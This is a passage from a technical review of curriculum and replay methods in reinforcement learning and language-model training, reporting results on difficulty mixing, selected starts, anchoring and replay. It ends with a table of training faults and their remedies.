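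Training on a mix of difficulties sometimes works better than ordering problems by difficulty. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), language models trained on a uniform mixture of logic problems were more accurate than models trained from easy to hard, by 3.7 percentage points when difficulty was defined as complexity and by 6.1 when it was defined as depth of reasoning. Training from hard to easy was also worse than mixing.

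Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, measured how many selected starts a learner can train on before its performance suffers. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, and some episodes began just before the step that was limiting its progress. Success is how far the arm opened the drawer when it began from the ordinary start, and each row summarises 16 training runs.

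| Share of selected starts | Average success | Median success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 73% |
| 10% | 69% | 74% |
| 30% | 70% | **81%** |
| 50% | 55% | 54% |

With 30% selected starts, most training runs improved but a few failed badly. The worst reached only 11%, compared with 55% for the worst run without selected starts. Wong suspects that the failed runs learned solutions that worked from the selected starts but not from the usual one. On a cube-lifting task, the same 30% share helped much more, with 14 of 16 runs learning the task instead of 7. The right share will differ between tasks, but these results are a reason to be wary of giving half or more of the starts to one difficult step.

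A coverage floor can protect against forgetting but still leave the robot with badly wrong odds for a hidden condition. If the mix of runs at the blind corner uses the true forklift rate in 20% and a rate of one half in the other 80%, a forklift appears in 42% of all runs, and the robot still learns to creep. Ordinary runs would have to make up more than 87.5% of the total to reverse that. Drawing the condition at its true rate, or correcting the updates as SAMPLR does, fixes the odds.

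### Anchoring to the original task

An *anchor* is a fixed share of training on the original task from its usual starts, and it also serves as a continuing test. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one in the survival game Craftax. In about 80% of the simulated environments, the agent practised selected skills, often starting from progress it had already made. In the other 20% or so, it played the ordinary game. If its success rate for a mastered skill in the ordinary game stayed below 45% for three checks, the program could put that skill back into practice.

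Over 2 billion steps, agents trained this way reached an average return of 46.7, compared with 41.9 for agents trained only on the ordinary game. A second group of three training runs reached 46.1. These results support the system as a whole, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it without the anchor, so the anchor's contribution is unknown.

They also found that total return is a poor check on individual skills. Agents trained with either of two other curricula had an average return of about 44, but one group defeated a certain enemy in 15% of episodes and the other in under 2%. An anchor should therefore report each skill separately.

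Developers of language models often use a different anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shen and colleagues compared it with replaying old successful answers. The penalty can preserve only what the starting model could already do, and it restricts useful changes. It led to more forgetting than replay did on mathematics problems. It worked better on programming problems, most of which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts.

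Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject. For the largest model, this loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 percentage points, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. A safety critic should replay old failures as well as successes, because if it replayed only successes it would learn that every state is safe.

### How to recognise each fault

| Fault | How it shows | What to try |
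|---|---|---|
| Wrong odds for a hidden condition | The condition is more or less common in training than in deployment, and the policy acts as if the training rate were true | Draw the condition at its true rate, or correct the updates |
| Over-caution | Speed or task completion falls in ordinary conditions, with little or no gain in safety | Remove situations that no policy could handle, and check the odds of hidden dangers |
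| Over-confidence | Results are good in easy conditions but collapse as the hidden danger becomes more common | Include more dangerous cases, with corrected updates |
| Forgetting | Success falls in states the policy used to handle, and recovers after a little practice there | Replay old states, or keep an anchor |
| Narrow solutions | Success is much higher from selected starts than from ordinary ones, and the gap grows | Use fewer selected starts |
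| Loss of trainability | Weights grow, value predictions rank outcomes less well, and high-priority levels stay unsolved | Limit the weights, or restart the network and retrain it on stored data |

Some gap in success rate between selected and ordinary starts is normal, because selected starts are often closer to the goal. In one of Wong's checks, success was 92% from selected starts and 74% from the ordinary one. With pass-or-fail results, a gap that large reaches twice its standard error after about 33 runs from each kind of start. That is two-thirds of the warehouse's remaining budget, so a tester with so few runs can detect only severe faults this way. Counting how often each hidden condition came up in training requires no extra runs.
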